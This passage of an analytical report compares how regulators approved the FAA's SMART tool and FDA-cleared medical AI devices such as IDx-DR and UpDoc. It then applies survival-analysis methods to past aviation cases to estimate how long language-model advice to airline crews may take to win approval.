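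*Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) reports a different complaint from some critics, who argued that SMART would not solve the larger problems of air traffic control. Airlines were either divided or changed their minds. The head of their trade body praised the program in June, but by September, according to a Politico report that the lawmakers cite, industry officials thought the tool was not yet "ready to immediately transform flight operations".

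### SMART as a precedent for language models

Because the FAA was both buyer and regulator, it could move quickly, and the lawmakers' letter, which was not binding, did not slow it down. An LLM could follow the same path if the FAA added one to SMART, for example to explain why the system recommends a reroute or to find similar days in the records, as CHATATC does. This would not require new aircraft certificates or changes to airline procedures. It may well be how an LLM first enters American air traffic operations.

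SMART is a much weaker precedent for the cockpit. The maker of a cockpit adviser cannot approve its own product, and a crew with failed hydraulics has no specialists to review the advice first. SMART also avoids the hardest problem for an LLM, showing that free-form answers are reliable. Engineers can compare a traffic forecast with actual traffic every day with little effort. Cockpit emergencies are rare, and there may be no agreed right answer to compare the advice with.

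SMART has also not been in service long enough to show how the public would react to a failure. On November 13, three days after the expansion, a rare and apparently unrelated nationwide ground stop brought it into the news. *FAA launched new AI ‘SMART’ tool* (O'Neill, 2026) reported the two events together. The timing alone is not evidence that SMART was involved, but the episode suggests that a new AI tool may come under suspicion after any large disruption, before the cause is known.

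The dates for SMART and for cockpit language models are below.

| System | First proposal | Working prototype | First approval | Mandate | First binding or automatic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | April 2026 at the latest | No public date | September 2026 | None | None |
| LLM advice to airline crews | March 2024 | March 2024, or March 2025 on a stricter reading | None by December 2026 | None | None |

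SMART's five-month wait is a minimum, because it covers only the time the FAA took to adopt an existing product. Airlines were using the company's software before the FAA bought it, and the head of the airlines' trade body said in June that people had talked about such a program "for decades". The wait for TCAS is counted from Morrel's 1956 paper. If SMART's wait were likewise counted from the first proposal for software that predicts and prevents congestion, it could be many years.

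## Medical devices: a faster comparison, 1995–2026

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took 85 days to clear UpDoc, an app that tells people with diabetes how much insulin to take. UpDoc's maker says the app uses a large language model to communicate with patients, which would make it the first cleared device known to do so. No aviation regulator seems to have let a language model advise an airline crew in flight.

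Approval therefore looks much faster in medicine, but the model in UpDoc probably does not choose the dose. Some earlier medical software also took as long to be approved as TCAS did.

### Approval by likeness

A company that wants to sell a moderate-risk device in the United States usually files a 510(k), named after a section of the law. It picks a similar device already on the market, called the predicate, and shows that the new one is "substantially equivalent". The two must have the same intended use, and technical differences must not raise different questions of safety or make the new device less safe or effective. The predicate may have reached the market the same way, in a chain that can go back to products sold before May 28, 1976, when modern device law began.

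The FDA has two other main routes for devices without a suitable predicate. Its review-time targets count only the agency's own working time, not the time a company spends answering questions.

| Route | Typical device | What the company shows | FDA's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Similar to one already on sale | Substantial equivalence | 90 days |
| De Novo | Novel, with low or moderate risk | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | 150 days |
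| Premarket approval | High risk | The same, usually with clinical trials | 180 days, or 320 with an outside panel |

A De Novo decision creates a new category of device, so later companies can use the first product as their predicate. *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) counts about 1,600 authorized AI devices, most of them cleared through the 510(k) route.

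A hospital can install cleared software without asking the FDA to approve the hospital or each of its scanners, but new cockpit equipment needs a separate approval for each aircraft model.

This speed often comes with thin evidence. A device can match its predicate well without anyone knowing whether either helps patients. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reports that only 34 of 1,357 authorized AI devices were linked to registered prospective trials, and that researchers had tested only three for their effect on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions.

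### From suspicious cells to a diagnosis

PAPNET, which the FDA approved in November 1995, is the oldest product on the agency's list of AI devices. It rechecked Pap smears that a laboratory worker had already judged normal. A neural network scanned each slide and displayed the 128 most suspicious images, and the worker used this information to decide whether to look again under the microscope. Despite the approval, PAPNET's maker filed for bankruptcy in 1999.

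In June 1998 the FDA approved ImageChecker, which marked suspicious areas on mammograms. The radiologist first read the images unaided and then looked at the marks, which were in effect recommendations to look again. Joshua Fenton and colleagues studied 43 American screening centers in 2007 and found that, at those that began using such software, the share of healthy women correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%. Biopsies rose by about 20%, without a clear increase in the share of cancers detected.

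Triage software recommends which patient a specialist should see first. ContaCT, authorized in February 2018, looks for blocked arteries in brain scans and sends an alert to a stroke specialist's phone. Radiologists still read every scan, so a missed alert leaves the patient in the normal queue. A similar product, BriefCase, flags blood clots in the lungs on scans done for other reasons. epocrates reports that BriefCase's alerts took 4.7 minutes, while cases without it took 220.9 minutes.

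Two months after ContaCT, the FDA authorized IDx-DR, the first AI system to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. A worker in a primary care clinic photographs the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months.

IDx-DR's developers enrolled 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites. Specialists at an independent reading center graded more detailed images of the same eyes, and their grades were the standard for judging IDx-DR's results. Among the 819 patients with usable results, IDx-DR detected 173 of the 198 with more than mild diabetic retinopathy (87%) and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 without it (90%). The trial's minimum targets were 85% and 82.5%, respectively.

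The FDA therefore accepted a system that missed about one case in eight. By the same counts, 27% of the patients it referred did not have the condition. Both errors are easier to tolerate than a wrong instruction in a cockpit. A false alarm leads to an eye examination, and because the disease usually develops slowly, a later test may still catch a missed case in time.

| Role stage | Example | FDA decision | Years since previous example |
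|---|---|---|---|
| Information | PAPNET | November 1995 | Not applicable |
| Recommendation | ImageChecker | June 1998 | 2.6 |
| Recommendation | ContaCT | February 2018 | 19.6 |
| Closest to automatic action | IDx-DR | April 2018 | 0.2 |

The sequence took about 22 years, as long as TCAS took to go from advising pilots to flying the maneuver through the autopilot. But the medical examples are separate products for different diseases, and no single system gained authority. Image recognition improved sharply only after 2012, which probably explains much of the long gap.

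The sequence also has no equivalent of binding advice, because doctors can normally overrule their software. Some medical devices acted by themselves long before IDx-DR. Implantable defibrillators, which the FDA approved in 1985, shock the heart out of a dangerous rhythm without waiting for human approval. The patient, like the pilot in an emergency that calls for Garmin's Autoland, is often unable to make the decision.

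### What the FDA cleared in UpDoc

The FDA received UpDoc's application on September 29, 2025, and cleared the product on December 23, according to the agency's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database. The company did not announce the clearance until June 25, 2026. In its press release, UpDoc (2026) called the product the first cleared medical software to use "patient-facing large language models".

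The clearance is narrower than the announcement, which describes a platform that can also arrange laboratory tests and coordinate care. The letter and summary from FDA (2025) cover a prescription app for adults with type 2 diabetes. It works as follows:

1. A clinician enters a treatment plan, including the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood glucose and the rules for adjusting the dose.
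2. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, by typing, chatting or speaking. A glucose meter can also send readings directly.
3. The software calculates the next dose from these data and the clinician's plan. By default, it can change the dose by no more than 20% at a time.
4. The app gives the patient the new dose. If readings or symptoms are worrying, it may tell the patient to eat something sweet, call the clinician or seek care. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to get medical attention.

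The predicate was d-Nav, an insulin calculator that Topflight Apps says the FDA cleared in 2019. It already calculated doses for patients to take at home. UpDoc mainly added voice and chat, symptom reports and the lock.

Neither the summary nor the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* mentions a language model. The decision summary names a "Conversation Service" and a "Clinical Service" but does not specify which one calculates the dose. It requires any later changes to preserve "deterministic insulin dosing logic", meaning that the same inputs must always produce the same dose. That condition would be very hard to meet if an LLM calculated the doses itself.

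The Clinical Service therefore very probably calculates the dose with conventional software, while the LLM turns the patient's words into data and explains the result. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, reaches the same conclusion from UpDoc's patents. It also cites 2024 news coverage that the company used several models, including GPT-4.

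UpDoc submitted software tests, cybersecurity tests and usability studies with patients and clinicians. According to the summary, "no clinical testing was performed". UpDoc's founders had led a randomized trial of a voice assistant for insulin at Stanford, but the trial ended in December 2022, more than a year before the company publicly described its use of LLMs. The FDA's documents include no error rate for the conversation.

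Such errors could still matter. Suppose a patient whose target is 80 to 130 says "one fifteen", but the model records 150. The calculator would then work correctly from a wrong number, as the Emirates flight computer did in Melbourne. If the calculator raised a 20-unit dose, the default limit would hold the new dose to 24 units. The clinician's maximum would stop repeated errors from raising the dose indefinitely, but even a modest overdose can be dangerous.

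The government has not endorsed UpDoc's claim to be first. After the FDA published its August 2026 discussion paper, a health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not authorized any device enabled by generative AI. The FDA may consider UpDoc's LLM a way to enter data rather than part of the device's medical function, or the spokesperson may have overlooked the device. Either way, UpDoc is weak evidence that the FDA would accept a recommendation written by an LLM.

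In *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, the law firm Steptoe expects successive applicants to give the model a little more of the decision. A cockpit developer could start the same way, with an LLM that listens to the crew while conventional software selects the approved checklist.

### Designations in America, certificates in Europe

Several companies want an LLM or a similar model to write part of the medical record. By late 2026, Aidoc and a Radiology Partners subsidiary had received FDA breakthrough designations for tools that interpret chest X-rays and draft reports, and Modella AI had received one for a tool that analyzes pathology images together with clinical data. In late November, Harrison.ai announced a designation for its report-drafting software.

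A breakthrough designation gives a promising device for a serious condition more contact with FDA staff and priority in review, but the company must still show that the device meets the requirements for marketing authorization before selling it. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) says that the product is for investigational use only and that only 16% of breakthrough devices have received marketing authorization. Many of the other 84% are still in development.

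In Harrison.ai's pilot study, radiologists who saw a draft finished their reports in about half the time. In a separate internal test, the drafts contained an average of 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. Neither figure measures the risk that a radiologist in a hurry will sign a draft containing a fluently worded mistake.

The FDA has cleared some products that sound similar. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) describes software built from a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The software finds and locates abnormalities, which does not require it to write anything. *DeepHealth gets FDA nod for AI tool that reads ultrasounds, creates reports* (Reuter, 2026) covers a tool that creates reports from breast scans, but software can fill in a standard report without an LLM.

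Europe seems to have gone further. Independent organizations called notified bodies certify most medical devices there, and in 2025 one certified Prof. Valmed, a German product that uses an LLM to answer clinicians' questions from a library of vetted medical documents. The product is in Class IIb, the second-highest risk class. It is probably the closest medical precedent for an LLM that advises a professional, and its certification came within about three years of ChatGPT's release. The evidence behind such certificates is mostly confidential, so outsiders cannot easily judge how demanding the review was.

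American developers can also reach patients before authorization through TEMPO, an FDA pilot that lets selected companies collect real-world data. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioral therapy over the phone with an AI voice agent. The FAA, by contrast, refused to let a company carry commercial cargo on an experimental aircraft to gather evidence. TEMPO does not count here as a first approval because, like Piedmont's TCAS trials, it only allows use in a trial.

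### The FDA's August 2026 proposals

On August 18, 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how it should evaluate generative AI. On its page for the paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency stresses that the paper is neither draft guidance nor a change in policy. The agency also leaves open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the paper's ideas.

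The software's risk has two axes. The first is how independently it acts, from giving general information, to directing someone to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to full autonomy. The second is how much harm a wrong output could cause. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists some of the FDA's examples. Among those that only give advice, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while telling someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency room is high risk. Automatically prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than automatically starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

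The FDA would judge how directive an answer is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the risk. It would also consider whole conversations, because a chatbot may begin with general facts and end by telling the patient what to do.

**Competency assessment.** Because nobody can test every question a patient might ask, the FDA suggests assessing a device roughly as medical schools and licensing boards assess doctors, with a broad examination followed by supervised practice. Developers would first run the finished product through benchmarks for abilities such as recognizing emergencies, staying within its permitted role, admitting uncertainty and calculating doses. They would repeat the same questions in different words to check that the answers stay consistent.

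Developers would then confirm performance under more realistic conditions. They might use past patients' records, actors playing patients, clinicians' reviews of real cases or a prospective trial, though not every device would need a trial of that kind. They could also run the device alongside normal care with its output hidden, as in EASA's proposed "shadow operations" for aviation.

For questions with no single right answer, the FDA might compare the device with a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". This could be much easier to meet than aviation's limits on how often equipment may fail, since the median clinician makes mistakes.

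**Relying more on monitoring after launch.** The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the company monitors it closely afterward. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that a study before launch tests one version at one moment and can bankrupt a small company. Innolitics sells services to such companies, so it has an interest in the outcome. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that the FDA has suggested this trade-off before but has been reluctant to accept it in practice.

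Monitoring also finds problems only after they have reached patients. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 1,000 and clinicians review a random 1% of conversations, they will see an average of one dangerous answer per 100,000 conversations, by which time about 100 patients will have received such advice.

**Updates to the underlying model.** A device maker may rent its model from a company that can change it at any time. The FDA asks how the maker should detect such changes and which ones should need permission. One option is a predetermined change control plan, in which the FDA approves a set of changes in advance. UpDoc's plan covers new types of insulin and extra languages but does not list a new language model. Model developers could also give the FDA confidential information about their models for several device makers to cite, but the FDA concedes that developers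 have little incentive to do so.

*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency received hundreds of comments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes, with refinements. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want developers to be responsible for safety and performance.

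Formal rules could take years. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance followed years later. But the agency approved its first change control plans as early as 2020, so individual decisions can come well before guidance.

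### Advice that needs no clearance

Some medical LLMs do not need the FDA's permission. In 2016 Congress excluded certain decision support software from the definition of a medical device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the software must support a health professional and let them independently review the basis for each recommendation. It also cannot analyze medical images. American doctors can therefore use OpenEvidence, which answers clinical questions and cites supporting papers, although the FDA has not cleared it.

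The list of clearances therefore understates how much clinicians already use LLMs. Aviation's nearest equivalent to the medical exclusion is for tablet applications whose failure would have only a minor effect. The medical exclusion is broader because it can apply even when a wrong answer could be serious. It depends mainly on whether the professional can check the advice, and a crew with failed hydraulics might not have time to do so.

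Software for patients does not qualify for this exclusion, but some of it avoids review as a wellness product. The glucose-sensor company Dexcom added generative AI recommendations in 2024 and said they needed no premarket submission.

### The dates for medical software

Each starting date below is the date of the earliest known proposal for that function, as with TCAS. The dates for older software are approximate, and an earlier proposal may exist.

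| Function and first approved product | First proposal | Working prototype | First approval | Mandate | First binding or automatic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Pap smear screening, PAPNET | Mid-1950s | By the early 1990s | November 1995 | None | None |
| Marks on mammograms, ImageChecker | 1967 | By 1990 | June 1998 | None | None |
| Autonomous retinopathy diagnosis, IDx-DR | 1996 | 1996 | April 2018 | None | April 2018 |
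| LLM conversation for insulin, UpDoc | January 2024 | January 2024 | December 2025 | None | None |
| LLM advice to clinicians, Prof. Valmed | By early 2023 | By 2023 | 2025, in Europe | None | None |

The wait was roughly 40 years for automated Pap smear screening, 31 for mammogram marks and 22 for autonomous retinopathy diagnosis. It was only two or three years for the two LLM products, which, like the iPad in the cockpit, used technology that other companies had already developed and sold. Medicine is therefore faster mainly after a technology works, since its inventors have also struggled for decades to reach that point.

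### Why medicine can move faster than aviation

Regulators can tolerate an error rate in medicine that they would not accept in an airliner, because one wrong insulin dose usually endangers one person, while one wrong maneuver killed 71 people over Überlingen. But copies of the same software can harm many patients separately. If an app made a million recommendations a year and one in 10,000 caused serious harm, it would injure 100 people a year. That is comparable to an airline accident, but the injuries would be scattered and probably wouldn't make front-page news.

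The FAA both licenses pilots and certifies aircraft, so when it reviews a new cockpit adviser, it must also resolve questions about training and procedures. The FDA regulates medical devices, while states license doctors. This division speeds up clearance as long as a doctor remains in charge, but causes problems when software does the doctor's work. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports doubts about the FDA's authority over such devices.

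States have taken different positions. Illinois banned AI-provided therapy in August 2025, and Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026, alleging that its chatbots posed as licensed psychiatrists. In December 2025, Utah authorized the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions autonomously, according to 3v.pages.dev's *Doctronic Secures $40 Million Series B*.

A medical device can also succeed in one country at a time, as Prof. Valmed did. Aircraft cross borders, and two TCAS units from different countries must coordinate their advice within seconds, so TCAS needed worldwide rules. A language model that advises only its own crew needs less coordination, but an international airline would still want foreign regulators to accept it.

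Medicine offers more real cases for testing a system before approval than aviation does. IDx-DR's developers could compare hundreds of its diagnoses with expert answers, but real cockpit emergencies are too rare for such a test. Aviation has better data after approval, because investigators can use flight recorders and radar to reconstruct an accident second by second. When a patient gets worse after bad advice, the illness alone may seem to explain it.

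The American Hospital Association wants the FDA's reporting system to capture AI faults better, according to 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. MedTech Dive found that patients, medical groups and manufacturers disagree about who should report them. Until they settle this, a medical LLM's clean record may partly reflect failures that nobody noticed, and would do little to reassure an aviation regulator.

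## Calculating waiting times from the past cases

Regulators took between one and 32 years to approve the nine aviation technologies whose full wait is known. The FAA cancelled two more programs, and another two technologies are still waiting. Based on all 13 cases, a newly proposed technology has about a 48% chance of getting its first approval within 10 years and about a 65% chance within 20 years. With so few cases, the 10-year figure could plausibly be from 24% to 74%.

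These estimates treat the next technology as an ordinary member of the group. They make no allowance for anything special about language models.

### Three clocks

The table lists the dates from the case histories. The last three columns show the time between those dates, rounded to whole years. A plus sign marks a minimum wait, used when a system was still unapproved in December 2026.

| System | First proposal | Prototype | First approval | Proposal to approval | Prototype to approval | Approval to greater authority |
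|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aviation** | | | | | | |
| TCAS | 1956 | 1974 | 1988 | 32 | 14 | 16 |
| GPWS | Late 1960s | About 1970 | 1971 | 3 | 1 | Unclear |
| EGPWS | Early 1990s | By 1995 | 1996 | 5 | 1 or more | Unclear |
| Ground windshear sensors | 1976 | 1977 | 1978 | 2 | 1 | None |
| Airborne windshear warning | By 1979 | By 1988 | By 1988 | 9 | Unknown | Unclear |
| Terminal Doppler radar | 1977 | 1984 | 1994 | 17 | 10 | None |
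| Reduced vertical separation | 1982 | Unknown | 1997 | 15 | Unknown | None |
| ADS-B | Early 1990s | Mid-1990s | 2001 | 10 | 6 | None |
| iPad as flight bag | 2010 | 2010 | 2011 | 1 | 1 | None |
| Microwave Landing System | Early 1970s | By 1978 | Cancelled 1994 | Cancelled after 22 | None | None |
| Advanced Automation System | 1983 | Incomplete | Cancelled 1994 | Cancelled after 11 | None | None |
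| ACAS X | By 2009 | Unknown | None | 17+ | Unknown | None |
| PilotEye | 2021 | Unknown | None | 5+ | Unknown | None |
| **Medicine** | | | | | | |
| PAPNET | Mid-1950s | By early 1990s | 1995 | 40 | About 4 | None |
| ImageChecker | 1967 | By 1990 | 1998 | 31 | 8 or more | None |
| IDx-DR | 1996 | 1996 | 2018 | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| UpDoc | January 2024 | January 2024 | December 2025 | 2 | 2 | None |
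| Prof. Valmed | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 | 2 | 2 | None |

Some entries are approximate. The wait for GPWS is the midpoint of a range from two to four years, and the wait for the Microwave Landing System assumes a start in 1972. PilotEye's wait is measured from its application because no earlier proposal date is available. ADS-B In and Out count as one case because they entered service together in Alaska. "Unclear" means that each airline's procedures determined how far crews had to obey a warning.

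The record leaves out enhanced vision, Garmin's Autoland and the FAA's SMART planning tool because they have no reliable date for a first public proposal. It also leaves out the Air Force's automatic ground avoidance system, which the Air Force approved itself. Autoland and SMART both appeared quick to outsiders, so omitting them may bias the record somewhat toward long waits.

Waiting times are much shorter when counted from the prototype than from the earlier starting point. Of the seven approved aviation systems with known prototype and approval dates, four took about one or two years to go from prototype to approval, and the others took 6, 10 and 14 years. Developers therefore spent much of the longest waits inventing something that worked. But a prototype does not guarantee approval. The Microwave Landing System had working equipment by 1978, and the FAA cancelled it 16 years later.

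The past cases provide hardly any evidence on the third clock, the time a system takes to gain more authority. TCAS advice took 16 years to become binding, while terrain warnings have been in airliners for 55 years without gaining the power to take over the controls. IDx-DR had full authority from the first day.

### When the clock starts for TCAS

The choice of starting date changes the TCAS wait more than any other uncertainty in the table. All four waits below end with United's first certified flights in January 1988.

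| Clock starts with | Date | Years to approval |
|---|---|---|
| Morrel's paper on collision avoidance | May 1956 | 32 |
| First demonstration of the transponder design | 1974 | 14 |
| FAA's choice of that design over its rivals | 1976 | 12 |
| FAA's decision to develop TCAS | June 1981 | 7 |

The seven-year figure, counted from 1981, measures how long a regulator needs once it has settled on a design and committed itself to developing it. Someone forecasting in 1956 could not have started from 1981, because nobody knew then that the decision would take 25 years or that it would come at all. A forecaster who uses the seven-year figure therefore has to add an estimate of the time until a regulator makes a similar commitment.

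Commitment is no guarantee either. Two years after choosing TCAS, the FAA committed itself to the Advanced Automation System, which it abandoned in 1994.

### A rule for finished cases

The simplest calculation uses only the nine approved aviation systems. In order, their waits were 1, 2, 3, 5, 9, 10, 15, 17 and 32 years. If the next technology is comparable, its wait is equally likely to fall in any of the ten positions around them: shorter than all nine, between the first and second, and so on up to longer than all nine. In general, with *n* finished cases, the chance that the next wait is shorter than the *k*-th shortest is

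k / (n + 1)

The fifth-shortest wait is nine years, so the chance of approval within nine years is 5/10, or 50%. The same rule gives a 40% chance within five years, 80% within 17 years and 90% within 32 years, the wait for TCAS. The remaining 10% is the chance of a longer wait.

The rule assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, but it requires the cases to be exchangeable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) informally describes an exchangeable sequence as one that is equally likely to appear in any order. A person who saw the ten waits without labels should have no reason to think that the newest was the longest or the shortest. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (Kuchibhotla, 2020) proves that every rank is equally likely under this condition.

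With only one finished case, the rule provides almost no information. It gives a 50% chance that the next advisory system will become binding in less than the 16 years TCAS took.

The rule's larger defect is that it ignores the four aviation systems that have not been approved. Two of them have waited 5 and 17 years so far, and the other two will never be approved.

### Counting the systems that are still waiting

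ACAS X has gone at least 17 years without approval, and nobody knows how much longer it will take. Statisticians call such a case censored. Leaving it out would discard the evidence from those 17 years, while recording 17 years as its final wait would understate how long approval takes.

Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Their usual solution is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which splits the follow-up into steps and multiplies together the survival rates for each step. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* (Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of 100 patients, of whom 5 die at the end of the first year and 10 at the end of the second. The survival rate is 95% in the first step and 85 out of 95, or 89.5%, in the second. Multiplying the two gives a two-year survival rate of 85%. A patient who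 leaves the study early counts only in the steps up to that point.

For technologies, "surviving" means remaining unapproved. Four of the 13 aviation systems gained approval within five years, which leaves 9/13, or 69%, unapproved. PilotEye then drops out of the calculation because its record ends at five years, leaving eight systems. One of them, the airborne windshear warning, gained approval at nine years, so the share still unapproved falls to 69% × 7/8 = 61%.

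This assumes that PilotEye's prospects after five years are the same as those of the other eight. That is a reasonable default, since its record stops in December 2026 only because that is the current date.

### Why cancelled programs need a different method

Cancellation is a competing event, meaning one that prevents the outcome of interest, here approval, from ever happening, so a cancelled program should not be treated as censored. The Microwave Landing System and ACAS X are both unapproved when their records end, but only ACAS X could still gain approval next year.

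Koller, Raatz and colleagues (2011) explain in *Competing risks and the clinical community* that a Kaplan–Meier estimate which treats competing events as censored describes a hypothetical world without those events. Even there, the estimate is valid only if the competing events are unrelated to the outcome, which the data cannot confirm. They reviewed 50 studies from leading medical journals in which patients were at risk of several outcomes, and found that 35 mishandled competing risks.

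The assumption is implausible for aviation programs. The FAA broke up the Advanced Automation System because it was late and over budget, so its prospects at year 11 were surely worse than those of a healthier program of that age. The virtual world is also hard to define. The Microwave Landing System would have had a very different future if the FAA had kept funding it than if nobody had invented satellite navigation.

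The cumulative incidence estimate avoids this by keeping approval and cancellation separate. At each step it multiplies two numbers:

1. The share of systems that have so far been neither approved nor cancelled.
2. The fraction of those still under observation that gain approval at that step.

Adding up the results gives the chance of approval by any date. Just before year 17, for example, 35% of systems are still waiting. One of the four under observation, the Doppler radar, then gains approval. That adds 35% × 1/4, or about 9 percentage points, and raises the chance of approval from 57% to 65% after rounding.

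The table works through both methods for the aviation cases.

| Years | Event | Under observation just before | Approved, by Kaplan–Meier | Approved, by cumulative incidence | Cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | iPad approved | 13 | 8% | 8% | 0% |
| 2 | Ground sensors approved | 12 | 15% | 15% | 0% |
| 3 | GPWS approved | 11 | 23% | 23% | 0% |
| 5 | EGPWS approved, then PilotEye's record ends | 10 | 31% | 31% | 0% |
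| 9 | Airborne windshear warning approved | 8 | 39% | 39% | 0% |
| 10 | ADS-B approved | 7 | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| 11 | Advanced Automation System cancelled | 6 | 48% | 48% | 9% |
| 15 | Reduced separation approved | 5 | 58% | 57% | 9% |
| 17 | Doppler radar approved, then ACAS X's record ends | 4 | 69% | 65% | 9% |
| 22 | Microwave Landing System cancelled | 2 | 69% | 65% | 22% |
| 32 | TCAS approved | 1 | 100% | 78% | 22% |

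Kaplan–Meier and cumulative incidence give the same estimates until the first cancellation, then diverge. By year 32, Kaplan–Meier implies that every technology is eventually approved, although the FAA had cancelled two of the 13. Cumulative incidence gives a 78% chance of eventual approval.

Neither method is very informative beyond year 17, when only two systems remain under observation. TCAS alone accounts for the last 13 percentage points of the 78%, and the final figure would be the same if TCAS had taken 25 or 40 years.

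Including the unfinished cases also lengthens the forecast. The rank rule reaches 50% at nine years, while the cumulative incidence estimate doesn't pass 50% until 15 years.

### How wide the uncertainty is

*Some considerations in the design and interpretation of antimalarial drug trials* describes a way to calculate the uncertainty by hand. The first step is to estimate how many fully observed cases would give as much information as the partly observed ones. Just before year 10, seven systems were under observation. One then gained approval, leaving an estimated share of 0.519 still unapproved. The effective number of cases is therefore (7 − 1) / 0.519, or about 11.6.

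Wilson's formula, a standard way to put limits around a percentage, then gives a 95% interval of 24% to 74% for approval within 10 years. For approval within five years, the estimate is 31%, with an interval of 13% to 58%. The more common Greenwood formula would have been a worse choice because, according to *Methods for Improving the Variance Estimator of the Kaplan–Meier Survival Function*, it understates uncertainty in small samples.

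Even these intervals are too narrow as a guide to the whole curve, because each applies to one date. *Confidence bands in survival analysis* reports a simulation with 1,000 samples of 200 survival times each. The usual 95% limits, drawn separately at each point, contained the entire true curve in only 38.8% of the samples. The intervals also account only for the chance variation in drawing these 13 cases rather than another 13 from the same source, not for mistaken dates or a badly chosen group.

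### How often accidents will push

Accidents prompted several of the mandates in this record, so the frequency of future accidents also matters. The rate of midair collisions is the easiest to calculate. According to Katz and colleagues, the world's jet transports fly about 75 million hours a year and collide about once in 650 million flight hours. That works out to roughly 0.115 collisions a year, or one every nine years.

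If collisions happen independently and at a constant rate, the chance of none in 10 years is e<sup>−1.15</sup>, or 32%, so the chance of at least one is 68%. The chance of none in nine years is 35%, so the nine years without a collision before the one over Washington in January 2025 were not remarkable.

Triggers used to be much more frequent. Katz and colleagues report that jets flew about an eighth as many hours in 1970, with a collision risk per hour nearly a hundred times higher. Those figures imply about 1.4 collisions a year. Supporters of a new warning system could then expect a new collision to strengthen their case almost every year, whereas supporters now may wait most of a decade. Traffic has grown since 1970, but by much less than the risk per hour has fallen.

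Many collisions would not lead an American regulator to act, because they would happen abroad and Americans pay less attention to crashes there. If a quarter of the world's jet collisions happened in the United States, a share assumed only for illustration, the chance of one there in 10 years would be about 25%. Small private aircraft collide far more often, about once in 4 million flight hours in the United States, but few of those collisions become national news unless they involve an airliner, as at Cerritos.

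As accidents become rarer, near misses may partly replace them as a source of pressure for change. Mozdzanowska and Hansman found some sign of this in efforts to prevent runway collisions, where known close calls seemed to be enough to create that pressure. They still expected acting on a predicted problem to be harder than acting on one that has already killed people, because opponents can dispute whether the predicted problem exists.

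Fewer triggers should delay mandates more than first approvals, since EGPWS is the only system in the table whose first approval clearly came sooner because of an accident. The 68% figure is therefore of limited use for predicting when a regulator will first approve a system.

It also matters whether an accident strengthens or weakens the case for automation. Dulles and Cerritos strengthened it, while the 737 MAX crashes weakened it. Überlingen could have done either. The TCAS software had failed to reverse its advice, but regulators concluded that pilots should obey TCAS more strictly.

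An accident can discredit a technology only if that technology, or something people regard as similar, is already in use. Before a system's first approval, most relevant accidents will therefore strengthen the case for it. After approval, accidents can strengthen or weaken that case. This pattern is not fully reliable, because Congress responded to the failure of one system on the 737 MAX by tightening the approval of new airliner designs in general.

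### Objections to the calculation

A forecaster can choose past cases to suit either a long or a short forecast, and both choices are defensible. The two systems that tell a crew which maneuver to fly suggest a long wait, since TCAS took 32 years and ACAS X is still waiting after 17. Choosing the iPad and the two medical products with language models instead gives a short wait, because all three were approved within about two years.

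The same event belongs to many groups, and its probability can change with the group used to describe it. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the other main interpretations of probability, including the view that probabilities are personal degrees of belief, have their own versions of the problem, although people often treat it as a defect of forecasts based on past frequencies. An engineer who ignores past cases and forecasts from a language model's merits therefore still has to decide whether to classify it as cockpit equipment, a tablet application or a conversational assistant.

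A partial remedy is to state a rule for including cases and apply it throughout. The rule here includes every civil aviation system in the record with a usable starting date. But anyone who writes such a rule after reading the histories already knows roughly what answer it will give, so it is more informative to try several other rules and see how much the answer changes.

Successful technologies leave better records than failed ones. Historians write about TCAS, but a proposal that went nowhere in 1965 may survive only in an archive. The resulting bias can be large. Counting only the nine approved systems raises the share approved within 10 years from 48% to 67%.

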